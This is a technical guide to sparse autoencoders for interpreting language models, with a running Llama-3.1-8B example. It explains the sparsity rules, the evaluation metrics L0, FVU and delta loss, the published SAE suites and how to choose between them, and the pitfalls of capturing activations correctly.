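# Training a sparse autoencoder or loading a published one: data, compute and validation

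## What a sparse autoencoder is and what the two routes involve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs to look for the concepts a model represents internally. Someone who wants an SAE for a particular model can train one on that model's activations or download the weights of an existing one. The running example for both routes is an SAE with a dictionary of 32,768 entries for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters.

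### Activations, the residual stream and sites

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each stage of the network. Such a vector is an activation. Its length, d, is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The model has 32 layers, and each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds an update to it, and the running vector that collects these updates is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out as a sum, leaving normalisation aside:

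h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's initial embedding, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the two blocks in layer k. A site is the place where a researcher takes activations, specified by the layer and by whether the vector is the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output. Llama-3.1-8B has 96 such sites, and a standard SAE covers only one.

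### Why a dictionary and not single neurons

Reading an activation one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a property called polysemanticity. There is even less reason to read single coordinates of the residual stream, because no operation in the network singles them out. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features (concepts) than it has neurons and gives each feature a direction in activation space that involves many neurons. If that is right, we should look for more than d directions (an "overcomplete" dictionary), only a few of which are active on any token. Sparsity also makes the search possible, because recovering 32,768 unknowns from 4,096 numbers has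 no unique answer unless nearly all of the unknowns are zero.

Two groups tried this on language models in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported directions that automated scoring rated as more interpretable than those from alternative methods. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of various sizes and studied one of 4,096 entries in detail. A year later, researchers were applying the method to large models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). He, Shu and colleagues (2024) published dictionaries for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B (*Llama Scope*), including some with 32,768 entries, the width used in the running example.

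Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without it, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. It therefore helps to distinguish latents from features, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) do in *Gemma Scope*. A latent is an entry in the trained dictionary, and a feature is the concept in the model that the latent is supposed to track. A given latent may not track any feature, so this needs to be tested.

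### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write x for an activation and m for the width, the number of latents. The encoder turns x into m numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc has m rows of length d, and W_dec has m columns of length d. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the latent's value f_i sets how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction x̂. σ enforces sparsity. Some implementations also subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which is equivalent to changing the encoder bias.

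Training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

that is, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty S on codes that are not sparse, with λ setting the exchange rate between them. Some recipes add an auxiliary term against latents that have stopped working. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, note that without pressure towards sparsity an SAE could reconstruct its input without disentangling anything. It is easy to see how: with 8,192 latents, one for the positive and one for the negative part of each coordinate, the 4,096 numbers of a Llama activation come back perfectly, and nobody has learned anything.

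An example with d = 2 and m = 4 is small enough to do by hand. Let the decoder directions be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), let the encoder rows be the same four vectors, and set the biases to zero. For x = (1.2, 1.7) the product W_enc x, whose entries go by the name of pre-activations, is

(1.2, 1.7, −1.2, 2.08)

where the last entry is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.7. This x lies almost exactly along the fourth direction, so a good sparse code uses latent 4 alone. With f = (0, 0, 0, 2.08) the decoder returns 2.08 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.248, 1.664), and the squared error is 0.048² + 0.036² = 0.0036. But three of the four pre-activations are positive, and σ has to remove two of them.

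### The sparsity rules

**ReLU with an L1 penalty.** The 2023 work used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and took the sum of the latent values (the L1 norm) as the penalty S. The L1 norm replaces a more direct penalty, the number of active latents, which gradient descent can't minimise because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. In the example, ReLU alone keeps three latents active and returns (2.448, 3.364), about twice the right answer. Lowering the encoder biases to −1.8 turns off the two unwanted latents, but it also cuts latent 4 from 2.08 to 0.28, and the reconstruction falls to (0.168, 0.224). This is shrinkage, and the L1 penalty encourages it because the penalty increases with the size of the active latents as well as their number. Scaling the encoder down and the decoder up also lowers the penalty without changing anything else. The usual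 way to prevent this is to hold every decoder column at length 1.

**TopK and BatchTopK.** Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the k largest pre-activations for each token. With k = 1, this gives the right answer for the example, at full size. But every token gets k latents, whether it needs them or not. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this by keeping the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens. In one BatchTopK dictionary they examined, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. The tokens at the low end were mostly BOS, the special token that many models place at the start of every sequence. A token's code should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, so after training they replace the selection with one fixed threshold, the average of the smallest values kept in each of a number of batches.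 *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method for all of its SAEs.

**JumpReLU.** Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own learned threshold θ_i. Pre-activations above the threshold pass unchanged and those below it become zero, so deciding whether a latent is active no longer distorts its size. Any threshold between 1.7 and 2.08 solves the example. The penalty is the number of active latents. A tiny shift in a threshold usually changes nothing on a given token, which leaves no gradient to train it with. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate how the average loss would change, using the pre-activations that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. λ controls sparsity only indirectly, so hitting a chosen level takes several runs.

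Each team found that its own rule performed slightly better. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues got better reconstruction from BatchTopK than from either, though on Gemma 2 2B JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less than BatchTopK did, except at the sparsest setting, k = 16. These differences matter to someone about to train a dictionary. Someone loading one needs to apply the rule the published weights are meant to be used with, which may differ from the rule used in training. He and colleagues, for example, trained with TopK and then converted the result to JumpReLU.

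### L0, FVU, delta loss and dead latents

Four measures describe how sparse a dictionary is and how well it works. L0 is the average number of active latents per token:

L0 = mean over tokens of #{i : f_i(x) > 0}

FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, divides the reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the mean activation x̄:

FVU = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean activation. Both measures need more than one activation, so this example applies the toy dictionary, with a JumpReLU threshold of 1.8 on all four latents, to four activations whose mean is (0, 1).

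| Activation x | Active latents | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.7) | 4 | (1.248, 1.664) | 0.0036 | 1.93 |
| (2, 0.1) | 1 | (2, 0) | 0.01 | 4.81 |
| (−1, 0.2) | none | (0, 0) | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| (−2.2, 2) | 2 and 3 | (−2.2, 2) | 0 | 5.84 |

L0 is (1 + 1 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 1, and FVU is 1.0536 / 14.22 = 0.074. Almost all of the error comes from the third activation, which clears no threshold. TopK with k = 1 has the same L0 but an FVU of 0.285, because it spends a latent on the third activation and then allows only one for the fourth, which needs two. BatchTopK with k = 1 picks the four largest pre-activations in the batch (2.2, 2.08, 2 and 2) and ends up with exactly the table above. ReLU with biases of −1.8 activates the same latents too, but shrinkage takes its FVU to 0.985. (These are hand-picked weights. Training under ReLU would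 find a better compromise, so the numbers show the direction of each effect and not its usual size.)

Publications define explained variance differently. He et al. use 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖², without subtracting the mean. Pooled over the toy data, this gives 0.942, compared with 0.926 for 1 − FVU, and the gap widens as the mean activation gets larger.

FVU treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not the model's later layers are sensitive to them. Delta loss measures the effect on the model's output. It is the rise in the average next-token loss (cross-entropy) when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation during a run of the model:

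delta loss = loss(model with x̂ in place of x) − loss(model unchanged)

A dead latent is one that never, or almost never, becomes active:

latent i is dead if f_i(x) = 0 on each of the last N tokens

Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of their latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest dictionary, which used them. Barez and colleagues mention a looser criterion, under which a latent is dead if it is active on fewer than 0.01% of tokens. A latent just under that cutoff would still be active about a thousand times in 10 million tokens, so the percentage of dead latents means little without the cutoff.

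### The steps of each route

To load a published sparse autoencoder, the researcher first picks a dictionary that matches the model and the site and has a suitable width and L0. He and colleagues published a suite for Llama-3.1-8B, and Lieberum and colleagues published Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 models. The researcher then runs the model locally on the text of interest and copies out the vectors at the site. Encoding them takes one matrix multiplication, a bias and the sparsity rule. In the running example, that is 134 million multiplications per token, under 2% of what the 8-billion-parameter model needs to produce the activation. Finally, as a check, the researcher also runs the decoder, computes L0, FVU and delta loss, and compares them with the published figures.

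To train a sparse autoencoder, the researcher first runs the model over a large body of text and collects the activations at the site. These need shuffling before use because neighbouring tokens from one document have similar activations. An optimiser then updates the encoder and decoder on one batch of activations at a time; Bussmann et al. and Lieberum et al. both use batches of 4,096. The researcher evaluates the trained dictionary with the same measures used to check a loaded one, but has no published figures to compare against. If the results are disappointing, the researcher trains again with a different λ, k or learning rate.

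### Why training needs so much more data

The two routes differ most in how much text they need. A loaded dictionary can encode a single sentence because its weights are already trained. Training a dictionary takes enough text to estimate all the weights in its two matrices, which number 2dm = 2 × 4,096 × 32,768 ≈ 268 million.

Sparsity also makes the task harder, because under the reconstruction loss a latent's weights receive a training signal only on tokens where the latent is active. Suppose L0 is 64, within the range of 32 to 150 that Barez and colleagues give as common for k. The average latent is then active on one token in 512. A million tokens would give it about 2,000 examples from which to fit its 8,192 weights, and a billion would give it nearly 2 million. But a latent for something that appears only once in a million tokens would get about one example from the million tokens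 and a thousand from the billion.

Actual training runs fit this arithmetic. Bussmann and colleagues used 1 billion tokens for widths up to 24,576, and Lieberum and colleagues used 8 billion for dictionaries of 32,768 latents, so a figure between the two is a sensible first guess for the running example. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for convergence rose roughly as m to the power 0.6 on GPT-2 Small and 0.65 on GPT-4, so doubling the width takes about 1.5 times as many tokens. They expect this pattern to break at some width, because otherwise the number of tokens training each latent would shrink towards zero.

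## Choosing a published dictionary

Loading a published dictionary avoids training on billions of tokens, provided that someone has trained one on the right model. As of the end of 2026, five suites meet most needs. Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) and Llama Scope (2024) are the oldest, and Llama Scope includes dictionaries for the model in the running example. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Google's Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope*, released by Alibaba's Qwen team in May 2026, has 14 groups of dictionaries for seven models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs, a suite for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models.

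In the table, K means 1,024, so 64K is 65,536 latents (some repositories write 65k for the same width). Layer numbers follow each suite's own convention.

| Suite and publisher | Model | Base or chat | Layers | Sites | Widths | L0 | Licence | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B | base | all 26 | residual, attention, MLP | 16K, 64K; residual at layer 12 every doubling to 512K; residual at layers 5, 12, 19 also 1M | several | CC-BY-4.0 | FVU, delta loss |
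| | Gemma 2 9B | base | all 42 | residual, attention, MLP | 16K, 128K; residual at layer 20 every doubling to 512K; residual at layers 9, 20, 31 also 1M | several | CC-BY-4.0 | FVU, delta loss, interpretability ratings for some |
| | Gemma 2 27B | base | 10, 22, 34 | residual | 128K | several | CC-BY-4.0 | FVU, delta loss |
| | Gemma 2 9B | chat | 9, 20, 31 | residual | 16K, 128K | several | CC-BY-4.0 | FVU, delta loss |
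| Llama Scope, Fudan University | Llama-3.1-8B | base | all 32 | residual, attention, MLP | 32K, 128K | one per dictionary | check repository | explained variance |
| Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | both | all | residual, attention, MLP | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 | CC-BY-4.0 | FVU, delta loss, automated interpretability scores |
| | the same five | both | four per model | residual, attention, MLP | 16K, 64K, 256K; residual also 1M | 10, 50, 150 | CC-BY-4.0 | as above |
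| Qwen-Scope, Alibaba | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen3.5-2B-Base | base | all (28 and 24) | residual | 32K | 50, 100 | check repository | uses such as steering |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base, Qwen3.5-9B-Base | base | all (36 and 32) | residual | 64K | 50, 100 | check repository | as above |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | chat | all 64 | residual | 80K | 50, 100 | check repository | as above |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | base | all (48 and 40) | residual | 32K, 128K | 50 at 32K, 100 at 128K | check repository | as above |
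| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs, Alibaba and Beijing Institute of Technology | Qwen3-1.7B | chat | all | residual, attention, MLP | 16K, 64K | 80, 160 | check repository | explained variance, delta loss, steering |
| | Qwen3-4B | chat | all | residual, attention, MLP | 16K | 80 | check repository | explained variance, delta loss, steering |
| | Qwen3-8B | chat | 0–8 | residual | 64K | 160 | check repository | no full evaluation |

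He, Wang and colleagues wrote that they would release the Qwen3-Instruct weights "in the coming months". Anyone planning to use them will need to check first that the repository is available.

Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, two widths and four types, so it offers no choice of L0. The fourth type is the transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from its input. Both Gemma suites also include transcoders. A transcoder's output isn't meant to match its input, so someone who loads one by mistake will see very high reconstruction error and may think the dictionary is bad.

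Smaller releases fill some of the gaps. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It tested their sparsity, their reconstruction and how well their latents steer the model towards behaviours such as talking like a pirate, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring each response from 0 to 10. Far fewer dictionaries are available for open reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, by the Hugging Face user dams2005, provides residual stream dictionaries for one such model. *Sparse Auto-Encoders (SAEs) for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list by the user dlouapre, includes a 64K-wide dictionary by the research group EleutherAI for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

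### Where to look

SAELens, an open-source Python library by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, has a registry of dictionaries that keeps up with new releases better than any table. The library loads a dictionary from two strings, a release and an id. For one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, these are `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical` and `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`. Together they specify the model, the checkpoint (`pt` for pretrained), the site, the layer and the width, but not the L0, which the user has to look up.

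The library also loads any dictionary on Hugging Face that was trained with SAELens. The release is then the repository's name, and the id is the path inside it. Searching Hugging Face for the `saelens` tag finds these dictionaries. A dictionary from another training library needs a new loader, unless the registry already has one. The loaded dictionary is an ordinary PyTorch module, which accepts activations from any capture tool as long as they have the right length. The code snippet that Hugging Face generates on repository pages, such as Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the 4B chat model, contains placeholders for the release and id. It also assigns three return values where the version 6 documentation assigns one, so the documentation is the better guide.

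Neuronpedia is a website where users can browse a dictionary's latents interactively before downloading it. Its front page lists releases newer than the large suites, including David Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4 and a set for Qwen 3.5. Its Hugging Face account shows recent updates to the repository `decoderesearch/qwen-3.5-saes`. The site also has a demonstration of Gemma Scope 2 on the 27B chat model and links to a tutorial notebook for it. The Gemma Scope 2 weights are in a separate repository for each model, linked from Google's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page on Hugging Face.

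### The checkpoint

The model checkpoint is the first thing to check because it rules out the most dictionaries. Checkpoint names are a common source of mistakes. "Qwen3-8B" is the chat model and "Qwen3-8B-Base" is the base model, but "Llama-3.1-8B" is the base model and its chat version has the suffix "Instruct". Google marks its base models "pt" and its chat models "it". Qwen-Scope uses base models except for Qwen3.5-27B. A dictionary trained on a base model often works on the matching chat model, but this needs to be measured.

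Dictionaries described as "trained on the chat model" also differ in the text used to train them. For the Gemma 2 9B chat model, Lieberum and colleagues wrapped ordinary pretraining documents in conversation markers. He, Wang and colleagues ran their chat models over FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. McDougall and colleagues had the Gemma 3 chat models answer real user prompts from two public datasets, then trained on the resulting conversations. Someone studying how a model behaves in conversation has the most reason to prefer this last kind, because it was trained on conversations.

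McDougall and colleagues also trained their chat dictionaries from existing weights, starting each one from the corresponding base dictionary. This makes each pair directly comparable, which helps in studying what chat training changed inside the model.

### The layer

When the research question doesn't fix the layer, a researcher can find a promising one before downloading any dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues wanted a latent that makes a model refuse requests. At each layer they subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean activation on harmful ones to get a candidate direction for refusal. They removed each candidate from the model's activations and picked the one whose removal left the fewest refusals of harmful requests. They considered only directions that caused some refusals of harmless requests when added and left the output on harmless requests nearly unchanged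 when removed, and they excluded the last fifth of the layers. The chosen direction came from layer 18 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 19 in Qwen3-4B. They then looked through the latents at that layer.

Reconstruction quality also varies unevenly with depth. In the same authors' residual stream and MLP dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B, the first two layers preserved most of the model's performance, layers 2 to 4 did markedly worse, and quality gradually recovered from layer 5 onwards. They suggest that the model mixes features more heavily in layers 2 to 4, but they didn't test this. A suite-wide average can hide a bad layer, so it is safer to look up the figure for the layer being used.

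On Gemma 3, the choice of layer also limits the choice of dictionary size and L0. Every layer has dictionaries of 16K and 256K features at an L0 of 10 or 100, but only four layers per model have the intermediate settings. These layers are at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, which in the 27B model means layers 16, 31, 40 and 53.

Layer numbering also differs between releases. Google's suites and the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs count layers from 0, while the Qwen-Scope paper counts from 1. An off-by-one error can be hard to spot because neighbouring layers produce vectors of the same length, so the code still runs.

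### The site

The residual stream is the natural place to start when testing whether a model represents that a piece of code has a bug, because it carries the updates of every earlier layer. The attention and MLP outputs are more useful for finding which layer computes this.

Published delta losses don't help much in choosing between sites. Lieberum and colleagues found consistently higher delta loss for residual stream dictionaries than for attention and MLP dictionaries, although FVU was about the same. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern on Gemma 3. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that a single block contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large relative error in its output does little damage, while all later layers depend on the stream. On Qwen3, however, He, Wang and colleagues found that attention dictionaries did worse than both residual stream and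 MLP dictionaries. The models and the training differ, so neither result refutes the other.

Published dictionaries also differ in which attention vector they are trained on. The Gemma suites use the concatenated outputs of the attention heads, before the final linear map (W_O) turns them into an update to the residual stream. He, Wang and colleagues use the vector after that map. "Attention output" in a repository's name could therefore refer to either vector, and the two may have different lengths.

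### Width and feature splitting

At equal L0, a wider dictionary reconstructs activations better, as Lieberum and colleagues confirmed on dictionaries from 16K to 512K latents. The widest dictionary that fits in memory may still not be the best choice, mainly because of feature splitting, in which several more specialised latents in a wider dictionary replace one latent of a narrow one. The extra width then adds finer distinctions among concepts that the narrow dictionary already had, but not necessarily new concepts.

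A made-up example shows why training may favour a latent for a combination of concepts. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for French text and (0, 1) for legal text. Of all tokens, 8% are French only, 8% legal only, 4% both and the rest neither. A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs every token perfectly, using both latents on French legal text, and its L0 is 0.08 + 0.08 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.24. A third latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct French legal text by itself, so L0 falls to 0.20 with reconstruction still perfect. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though it has learned no new concept.

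It is also worse for anyone who wants to detect French. The "French" latent is now inactive on a third of French tokens (4 of every 12) because the specialised latent activates on them instead, which is called feature absorption. A researcher who checked the "French" latent's strongest examples would see only French tokens and would not discover that it misses a third of them.

It is still unclear how much this happens in real dictionaries and how much it matters. He, Wang and colleagues found that their 64K attention dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B preserved the model's performance less reliably than the 16K ones at the same L0, and did especially poorly at layer 2. They named splitting and absorption as possible causes but did not test for either. McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries for the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B reconstructed better without a significant change in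 interpretability scores. To produce those scores, a language model reads texts where a latent is active and texts where it isn't, writes an explanation, and then uses the explanation to sort a shuffled set of texts into the two groups. I don't find the scores very reassuring about absorption, because a narrow latent can be very easy to explain, and the texts it wrongly misses are probably rare in such a set.

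McDougall and colleagues also used Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of the dictionary reconstruct the activation on its own and so favors keeping broad latents. Whether this resolves feature splitting is one of the open problems they list.

A wider dictionary also requires more data, even when it needs no training. With L0 at 50, the average latent is active on one token in 328 for a 16K dictionary and one in 5,243 for a 256K dictionary. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, that is about 30 activations per latent in the 16K dictionary and about two in the 256K one, and two is too few for most statistics. A 16K or 32K dictionary is a sensible start for a small dataset or for a broad concept such as the language of a text. A wide dictionary makes more sense for something specific that the narrow one has missed.

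Anyone who wants to study feature splitting should use the residual stream dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues trained these at every doubling of width from 16K to 512K, with matching sparsity penalties. The Qwen-Scope dictionaries for the two "A3B" models are a poor substitute because the wider ones also have twice the L0, so comparing them can't separate the effect of width from that of L0.

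### L0

A dictionary with a higher L0 reconstructs better but leaves more to read. For a document of 1,000 tokens, an L0 of 10 gives about 10,000 active entries, and an L0 of 100 gives about 100,000. He, Wang and colleagues found that on Qwen3-1.7B, raising L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on the variance explained but generally lowered the delta loss. Variance explained is therefore a weak basis for choosing L0, at least in that range.

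Two dictionaries with the same L0 may differ in how often individual latents are active. Some of the Gemma Scope dictionaries contain a cluster of latents that are active on a very large share of tokens. If ten latents were active on every token, a dictionary with an L0 of 50 would have only 40 left to distinguish one token from another. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty against such latents, and its aggressive form eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that rarer latents tend to be easier to interpret.

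An L0 around 50 is a reasonable default for reading latents by hand. An L0 of 100 or above is better for experiments that put the reconstruction back into the model, because reconstruction errors then affect the model's output.

### Download sizes

The two weight matrices make up nearly the whole file. At 32 bits, or 4 bytes, per weight, a dictionary takes

size in bytes ≈ 4 × 2dm = 8dm

For Qwen3.5-27B, with d = 5,120 and m = 81,920, each dictionary has 839 million weights and takes 3.4 GB. The biases add only 87,040 parameters, about 0.01% more. The dictionaries for all 64 layers take 215 GB, or about 430 GB with both L0 settings.

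| Dictionary | d | m | Weights | One dictionary | Every layer listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 32K | 2,048 | 32,768 | 134 million | 0.54 GB | 15 GB (28 layers) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32K | 4,096 | 32,768 | 268 million | 1.1 GB | 34 GB (32 layers) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 64K | 4,096 | 65,536 | 537 million | 2.1 GB | 77 GB (36 layers) |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 80K | 5,120 | 81,920 | 839 million | 3.4 GB | 215 GB (64 layers) |
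| Gemma 2 2B, 1M | 2,304 | 1,048,576 | 4.8 billion | 19 GB | 58 GB (3 layers) |

The dictionary in the last row has nearly twice as many weights as the 2.6-billion-parameter model it describes. Storing the weights at 16 bits instead of 32 halves the file size. Lieberum and colleagues compared 32-bit weights with bfloat16, a 16-bit format, for both the dictionary and the language model, and found a negligible difference in delta loss. A researcher short of GPU memory can therefore convert the weights after downloading them. Few projects need a whole suite, and in the running example, the weights for one layer and one site fit in about a gigabyte.

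### Gaps that leave only training

Outsiders can neither train a dictionary for a closed-weight model nor use a published one, because both require the model's activations. Gao and colleagues could train a dictionary on GPT-4 because they worked at OpenAI. The owner of a private fine-tune has the activations but will find no dictionary made for that model, and can either try the one for the original checkpoint or train a new one.

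Some layers and sites still have no published dictionary. Qwen-Scope has nothing for attention or MLP outputs, Gemma Scope covers three of the 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B, and the Qwen3-Instruct suite stops at layer 8 for Qwen3-8B. Some sites that seem to be missing are covered under another name. For example, the residual stream entering layer 13 is the same vector that leaves layer 12, so a dictionary for one works for the other. The stream between a layer's attention and MLP blocks is a different vector, and none of the five suites covers it.

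Llama Scope includes a 32,768-latent dictionary for all 96 sites in Llama-3.1-8B. Training a new one would make sense only for someone who needs a different L0 or a dictionary trained on text unlike the general-purpose corpus used for the published ones.

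## Capturing activations and running the encoder

The latents of a published dictionary are meaningful only for vectors prepared the way its publisher prepared them. Most mistakes in the preparation, like the off-by-one layer error, cause no error message. The procedure, in order, is:

```
ids = tokenise(text)                    # 1. as the publisher did
run the model on ids up to layer l      # 2. check how the publisher counts layers
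x = copy of the vectors at the site     # 3. one vector of length d per token
x = x without the excluded tokens       # 4. often BOS, EOS and padding
x = scale(x)                            # 5. only if the weights need it
f = sparsity_rule(W_enc x + b_enc)      # 6. subtract b_dec first if the weights need it
store (token, latent, value) for f > 0  # 7.
```

### Tokenising the text

The tokeniser has to come from the same checkpoint as the model. For a dictionary trained on a base model, the input is plain text, with a BOS token in front if the model uses one. The Llama and Gemma tokenisers add this token by default, but Qwen's doesn't, so the first token of a Qwen sequence is ordinary text.

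Chat models need a template, which puts special markers around each turn of the conversation. For Llama and Gemma, the template's output already begins with BOS, and tokenising that output with the default settings adds a second one. Printing the first few token ids is enough to catch the duplicate.

Sequence length also matters because a token's activation depends on how much text came before it. Gao and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens in all their experiments, so their dictionaries were not trained on activations from beyond position 64. On Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction loss was close to zero at the start of a sequence and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. In residual stream dictionaries, it kept rising and gradually levelled off. Cutting a corpus into very short pieces will therefore make reconstruction look better than it would on longer sequences.

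### Running the model to the right layer

Most researchers run open models with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can return a list called `hidden_states`. The list begins with the embeddings, so the output of layer 15 (counting from 0) is entry 16. The code in caiovicentino1's *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, for example, reads `hidden_states[19]`. In Llama models, the last entry is the residual stream after the model's final norm, so in a 32-layer model entry 32 isn't the raw output of layer 31.

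A hook avoids both problems. It is a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen part of the model finishes running, and a hook on `model.model.layers[15]` receives exactly what layer 15 returns. In TransformerLens, a library that names each internal vector of a model, this vector is `blocks.15.hook_resid_post`.

*Qwen-Scope* numbers layers from 1, but Qwen numbers the files for the 9B model from 0 to 31. Decode Research's SAELens registry page *qwen3.5-27b* pairs the file `layer0` with the output of `model.layers.0`. Layer 16 in the paper is therefore `layer15` on disk.

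By default, TransformerLens rewrites some of a model's weights on loading, which keeps the predictions the same but changes some of the internal vectors. One of these changes is centring, which makes the entries of every residual stream vector average zero. This is harmless to a model whose norms subtract the mean anyway, but a dictionary trained on the raw vectors then gets inputs unlike those it was trained on. In the toy dictionary from the first section, centring turns (1.2, 1.7) into (−0.25, 0.25). The pre-activations become (−0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05), all below the threshold of 1.8. In 4,096 dimensions, centring removes only one direction, so the damage is usually smaller and harder to notice.

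The other main change is folding, which moves a norm's learned multipliers into the matrix that follows it. Folding changes only the vector between the norm and the matrix, not the residual stream. Decode Research's *Usage Guide* for SAELens recommends loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`, which turns off all of this processing, because most SAEs were trained on raw activations. OpenAI's example code for its GPT-2 dictionaries turns off only centring.

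The Gemma Scope transcoders are an exception because they need folding. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on vectors taken just after the norm in front of the MLP block, with the norm's multipliers already folded into the MLP's weights. Their loading code sets `fold_ln=True` and switches centring off. According to a note in that code, centring is valid only for models with LayerNorm. Gemma and Llama use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

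The forward pass can stop at the site because later layers don't affect the activation. Capturing the output of layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B requires running only the first 16 of its 32 layers.

### Copying the vector at the site

Capturing residual stream activations takes one line of code, but the correct line depends on the version of Transformers. A layer returns either the activations themselves or a tuple whose first element is the activations. `output[0]` is correct for a tuple, but if the layer returns the activations directly, this indexing selects only the first text in the batch. The example in the SAELens guide checks for a tuple before indexing.

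Gemma models normalise the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream, so the MLP output can be captured before or after the norm. Lieberum and colleagues trained on the output after the norm, as did McDougall and colleagues for Gemma 3. In Transformers, the right place for the hook is `post_feedforward_layernorm`, because a hook on `mlp` captures the output before the norm. Llama has no norm there, so code written for Llama captures the wrong vector when reused on Gemma.

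The Gemma suites use the attention output from before the output projection W_O, so the hook has to copy the input of the module `o_proj`. Copying the module's output instead causes a shape error on Gemma 2 2B, because the encoder expects 2,048 numbers (256 from each of eight attention heads) and the vector after the projection has 2,304. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same mistake causes no shape error, because the 32 heads produce 128 numbers each, or 4,096 in total, which is also the length of the residual stream.

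SAELens stores the site's name with the dictionary, and using that name is safer than relying on the repository's title. `sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name` gives the TransformerLens name, and some dictionaries also have `hf_hook_name` for Hugging Face models. The same metadata can include the model's name and context size.

### Dropping the excluded tokens

Lieberum and colleagues did not collect activations from BOS, EOS (the end-of-sequence token) or padding. Gemma Scope dictionaries were therefore never trained to represent those tokens, and the latents they return for them mean little. The BOS vector is also often among the massive activations, which can dominate an average, and with ten-token prompts it is one in every eleven vectors averaged.

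BOS must stay in the model's input even though its vectors are excluded, because later tokens attend to it and their activations change without it. The safest way to select the vectors to drop is by token id and the padding mask. Dropping the first position works for a single prompt, and one of the SAELens examples computes L0 that way. But in a left-padded batch, the first position of a shorter text holds padding and its BOS comes later.

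Dictionaries for chat models can exclude more tokens. For the Gemma 2 9B chat model, Lieberum and colleagues left out the tokens that open the user's turn. Their activations have much larger norms than those of other tokens and are the same in every document, so there is little to learn from them.

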